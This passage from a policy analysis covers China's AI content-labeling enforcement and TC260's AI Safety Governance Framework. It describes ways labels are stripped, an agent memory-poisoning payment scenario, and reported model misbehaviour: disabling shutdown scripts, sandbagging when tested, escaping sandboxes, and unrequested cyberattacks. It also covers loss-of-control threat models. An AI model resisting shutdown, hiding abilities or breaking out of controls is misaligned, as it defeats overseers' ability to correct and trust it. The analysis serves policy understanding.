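The clearest case against generation services came on 28 April 2026, when the CAC announced that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI content effectively: the video editor Jianying, the character app Maoxiang and Jimeng AI. It found violations of the Cybersecurity Law and of the rules on generative AI and labeling. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that local officials summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalized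 the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the statement gave no details of the penalties. The reports also don't identify which labels were missing, so it is unclear whether Jimeng's paid option contributed to the violations.

### How much AI content still goes unlabeled?

Enforcement totals cannot show how well companies comply, because nobody knows how much AI content people upload. Zilan Qian's OCPL article puts video uploads across the Chinese internet at more than 130 million a day, so even several million removals over months is small by comparison. In early June 2026, Qian still found many obviously AI-made videos without labels on WeChat and Xiaohongshu. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* describes unlabeled AI landscapes and clips that mix real and generated footage. These observations show that violations are easy to find, but not how common they are.

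A better test would be to post files known to be AI-made and count the labels. In a study of social media platforms outside China, the online publication Indicator found in March 2026 that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labeled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models, but significant gaps remained elsewhere, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media. Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of Chinese platforms.

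China also has no binding standard for how accurately platforms must detect AI content. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors recognized 91% of fully AI-made images but only 55% of real images that AI had partly altered. Platforms have also flagged human work as AI-generated so often that some digital artists livestream themselves drawing to prove the work is theirs. A stricter detection rule would catch more AI content but would probably also produce more false accusations.

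### Screenshots, copied text and watermarks

The implicit label is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the original metadata, and converting the format, exporting from editing software or uploading to another platform can also remove it. The explicit label usually survives a screenshot, but the user can crop it out. Without either label, the platform depends on the user's honesty or its own detector. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes the same weakness in C2PA, a metadata standard that several Western companies use to record where content came from.

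Copied text is even harder to trace, because pasting a chatbot's answer into a message transfers the words but no file metadata. Zhipu's chatbot adds a disclaimer to copied text, according to Caixin Global's digest, but the user can delete it.

An invisible digital watermark in an image, audio or video file can survive some operations that erase metadata, because it changes the content itself in ways that software can detect. The Measures encourage such watermarks and the standard permits them, but neither requires them. The CAC says it chose cheaper methods such as metadata because watermarks in multimedia files and implicit labels in text are still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs.

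That is a reasonable defense, since watermarks can fail too. OCPL notes that strong compression, or regenerating an image with another model, can damage or destroy them. But easily removed labels work best when the user isn't trying to deceive anyone. The guesthouse owner would probably have left the label on his AI-generated Maybach, while someone fabricating a disaster picture has a reason to remove it by taking a screenshot and cropping it. Article 10 prohibits maliciously removing labels or supplying tools to do so, yet OCPL found removal software on GitHub and paid removal services on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

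### Models run in private and abroad

Like the Interim Measures, the standard covers only generation services open to the public. A company that hosts an open-weight model as a public service therefore has to label its output, but a person who runs the same model on a home computer for private use does not.

That person must declare that the content is AI-generated when they post it on a Chinese platform. If they don't, the platform has no metadata or visible label to check and can rely only on its detector. Developers could release their models with software that adds labels automatically, but anyone who controls the code could turn it off.

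Foreign services create a similar gap. The overseas version of Seedance 2.0 omits visible watermarks by default, and people in China can access it through VPNs. OCPL concludes that closing this gap would probably require international coordination on labeling standards.

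## How far does the Framework address the risks of the most capable models?

The safety assessment and the labeling rules deal with what a service shows the public. TC260 addresses frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable models, in the AI Safety Governance Framework. The current version, 3.0, describes models that deceive their testers and resist shutdown, and warns that AI has begun to improve itself. But the Framework is only advice, and TC260 has not turned these warnings into tests that a model must pass before launch.

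TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. It wrote the text under the CAC's guidance, with help from companies, research institutes and the CAC's data and technology center, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

### How the Framework is organized

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has five parts and three appendices. The first part sets out principles, and the second sorts risks into three classes:

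- **Inherent risks** come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment.
- **Application risks** arise when people use AI badly or maliciously, or when it fails in use.
- **Derivative risks** are wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, and include AI escaping human control.

The third part proposes technical countermeasures for each class of risk. The fourth covers governance, including regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision. The fifth gives guidelines for people who develop models and for those who build, run or use applications. The appendices cover risk grading, AI agents and principles for trustworthy AI.

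### Weapons and loss of control in version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its two main proposals were that developers keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training and get better at tracing what people ultimately use their systems for. Neither measure involves testing whether a finished model can help someone make a weapon.

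TC260 listed loss of control last among its "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the social order. It described a future AI that might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. Its two countermeasures for ethical risks were emergency controls for AI in key sectors and filtering to prevent discrimination. Emergency controls might help in a crisis, but TC260 did not explain how they would work against a system that resisted them.

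TC260's boldest proposal, in the chapter on governance, was to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold" and require them to have safety protections from design and research onwards. Such a rule could have covered models inside a laboratory, which the Interim Measures exempt. TC260 gave no figure for the threshold. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) interpreted the passage as a proposal for future regulation. The law firm also noted that, unlike the EU's AI Act, TC260 sorted risks by type rather than severity.

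Even so, *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organization Concordia AI, described the Framework's treatment of frontier risks as substantial.

### What version 2.0 added

TC260 released version 2.0 of the Framework on 15 September 2025. The new version kept the overall structure but added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

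The loss-of-control scenario also became more specific. TC260 now suggested that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports. TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said it was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

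On open-source models, TC260 had warned in 2024 mainly that flaws in a foundation model could spread to products built on it. Version 2.0 also warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". In response, TC260 proposed stronger assessments of how security flaws spread, which does little to stop criminals from deliberately retraining a model. In the Carnegie Endowment article *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) called this remedy "unsatisfying" but considered it significant that TC260 had acknowledged the risk at all.

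### Self-improving AI and catastrophic risk in version 3.0

The preface to version 3.0 describes AI's shift from answering questions to carrying out tasks. TC260 warns that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, with models that learn and optimize autonomously and improve themselves recursively, each generation helping to build a better one. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can predict and control. In 2024, TC260 described uncontrollable AI only as a future danger.

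In the principles of version 1.0 of the Framework, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 extends that principle to risks to human survival and development. Another principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times.

TC260 also calls for active research into shared norms for dealing with AI's catastrophic risks. This is a modest commitment, since it covers researching norms rather than adopting them, and the passage does not define "catastrophic". The passage also describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

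### Models that deceive, hide abilities or resist shutdown

TC260's list of inherent risks includes models that behave in ways their developers do not expect. To complete a task, such a model may take system permissions or outside resources without authorization and bypass safeguards. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A box in the text gives three examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports:

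- Some models kept working after users told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognized that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favorable result.
- Some broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their test scores.

TC260 doesn't name the models, but The Straits Times reports two similar cases. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute.

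TC260 concludes that such behavior makes models harder to control, interrupt and evaluate for safety. The evaluation problem also affects TC260's own filing tests, because a good score is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use if the model can recognize the test.

### Autonomous cyberattacks

In version 1.0, TC260 treated AI mainly as a tool that attackers could use to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords or write malicious code. In version 3.0, it also warns that an agent with a legitimate goal may start an attack that nobody asked for. If the agent has network access and permission to run programs, and its constraints and monitoring are weak, its faulty reasoning can lead directly to a real attack. TC260 says a severe case could cause widespread disruption without warning.

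The Framework cites research in which advanced models completed multi-step simulated attacks and escaped their test environments. It also predicts that defenses based on fixed rules and known attack patterns will become ineffective because AI can adapt its tactics.

### The agent risk framework

Version 3.0 gives agents and embodied AI, such as robots, their own entries in the list of risks. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls this a structural shift in governance because what agents do in software now has effects in the physical world.

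TC260 divides the risks of agents into four groups.

| Source of risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | The agent has too much authority, or an attacker steals its credentials or impersonates it |
| Reasoning and planning | The agent misunderstands its task or drifts from it, or an attacker hijacks its goal |
| Use of tools | An attacker tampers with a tool or with the data it returns, or the agent overloads a resource |
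| Memory | The agent keeps information it should not or remembers it wrongly, or an attacker plants or steals memories |

These risks can combine. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its invoices. An attacker sends an email with false bank details, and the agent stores them in its memory. A week later, the agent uses its payment permission to send money to the attacker. The company could reduce the risk by limiting the agent's permissions, checking what enters its memory or having an employee approve each payment.

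Appendix 2, a framework for managing agent risks, is by far the longest appendix, at nine pages in the Chinese text. The CAC and other agencies had already issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. Under those guidelines, developers should become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times.

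### How the risk grading works

TC260 grades risk on three dimensions and calls for countermeasures to match the grade. The first is the application scenario, or what people use the system for. An error in a hospital or a power grid can do more damage than one in a shopping assistant. The second is the system's level of intelligence. The third is the scale of use, since a fault in a service with 100 million users can affect far more people than one in a small company's internal tool.

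Grading risk by scenario, level of intelligence and scale works well for ordinary products, but it is less suited to a powerful new model that only a few dozen researchers use inside a laboratory. The scale would be tiny and the scenario might look harmless, so only the level of intelligence would indicate danger. If regulators averaged the three dimensions, they could give such a model a low grade. To recognize the risk, they would have to let a high level of intelligence outweigh the other two.

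### Open-weight models

In version 3.0, TC260 identifies weaknesses in the safeguards of both closed and open-source models. The company behind a closed model designs its safeguards alone, so outsiders can't easily inspect them and users can't adjust them. With an open-source model, users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy after release. Assessing an open-source model before release is therefore crucial, because the developer can't recall it if they discover a dangerous ability later.

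The presenter of a CCTV interview, reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said that version 3.0 also sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. Because the document is non-binding, other rules are needed to make these red lines binding.

China also has reasons not to restrict open models too tightly. Its developers argue that security teams can inspect and adapt such models for defense. Hugging Face's response to its July break-in supports this argument. The company told reporters that it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyze the attack after more restricted American models proved less useful.

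### Thresholds, tests, outside evaluation and pauses

A capability threshold is one of several mechanisms that could turn the Framework's warnings into safeguards. It would trigger extra duties once a model could do something dangerous. TC260 proposed a threshold in 2024 and now includes the level of intelligence in its grading, but the duty to file still does not depend on what the model can do.

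The Framework also does not require a test before a company trains a model or uses it internally. Version 3.0 includes guidelines for developing models, so TC260 does advise laboratories before launch, but they are free to ignore the advice.

China has some outside evaluation. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, describes a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology center says in the same report that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Wang's remarks suggest that the system Li describes is far from complete.

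Chinese standards let developers commission third-party assessments, but the government has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Concordia AI does some outside testing, and in August 2026 its *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. However, Concordia AI cannot make developers act on its findings.

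The Framework cannot impose a duty to pause, and the Chinese government has shown little interest in one. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed American AI leaders' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither agreed to slow down.

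Google DeepMind's safety framework is more specific about what should trigger action. The company defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. But a review of the April 2026 version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that it still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited external accountability. In China, by contrast, a regulator, the CAC, can keep a service off the market, but the assessment it relies on includes no test of dangerous capabilities.

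### Could filing become a gate for dangerous models?

On an optimistic reading, the Framework is a step toward binding rules. The CAC could start imposing them without a new law, because TC260 already writes the criteria for the safety assessment. If TC260 added a test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, a provider whose model failed might be unable to complete its filing. Wen says that regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark even though it is not mandatory. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likewise presents the annual updates as a way for the CAC to maintain its influence.

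In version 1.0 of the Framework, TC260 called for standards on explicit and implicit labels, and within a year China had a mandatory standard for both. The Framework may not have caused this, since China had required some labels since 2020, but it did indicate what was coming. Standards for agents may develop in a similar way. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report in which a major Chinese standards body identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards.

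A skeptic could read the Framework as unenforced guidance alongside binding rules on content. Unlike labels, the capability threshold proposed in version 1.0 did not make it into the filing rules. TC260 briefly included a warning about weapons and self-copying AI in TC260-003, then left it out of the national standard. A week after releasing version 2.0, the committee published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, but they did not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that the Chinese government had put AI safety on its agenda but had not made up its mind about it.

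The skeptical reading better describes the rules now in force. The optimistic one is a plausible forecast, because the CAC already has the filing procedure and would mainly need TC260 to add the right tests. Even then, filing would be a limited safeguard because it applies at public launch. The self-improvement that TC260 warns about could happen inside a laboratory, and some of the escapes TC260 describes happened during testing.

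### The standards planned in November 2026

Newer plans could cover more of the development process. In early November 2026, Bloomberg and other outlets reported that China was preparing wide-ranging AI safety standards covering systems from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports. In one description, the standards were among the most comprehensive efforts to address the possibility of AI escaping human control. An official named Wang said planned legislation would also cover data, computing power and algorithms, and regulate key uses of AI.

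The standards were still in preparation, and the reports gave no timetable. It is unclear which body would issue them, whether TC260 would draft them, and whether they would be mandatory. Standards that covered development could apply to a model before anyone offered it to the public, but only mandatory standards would require a laboratory to test it at that stage.
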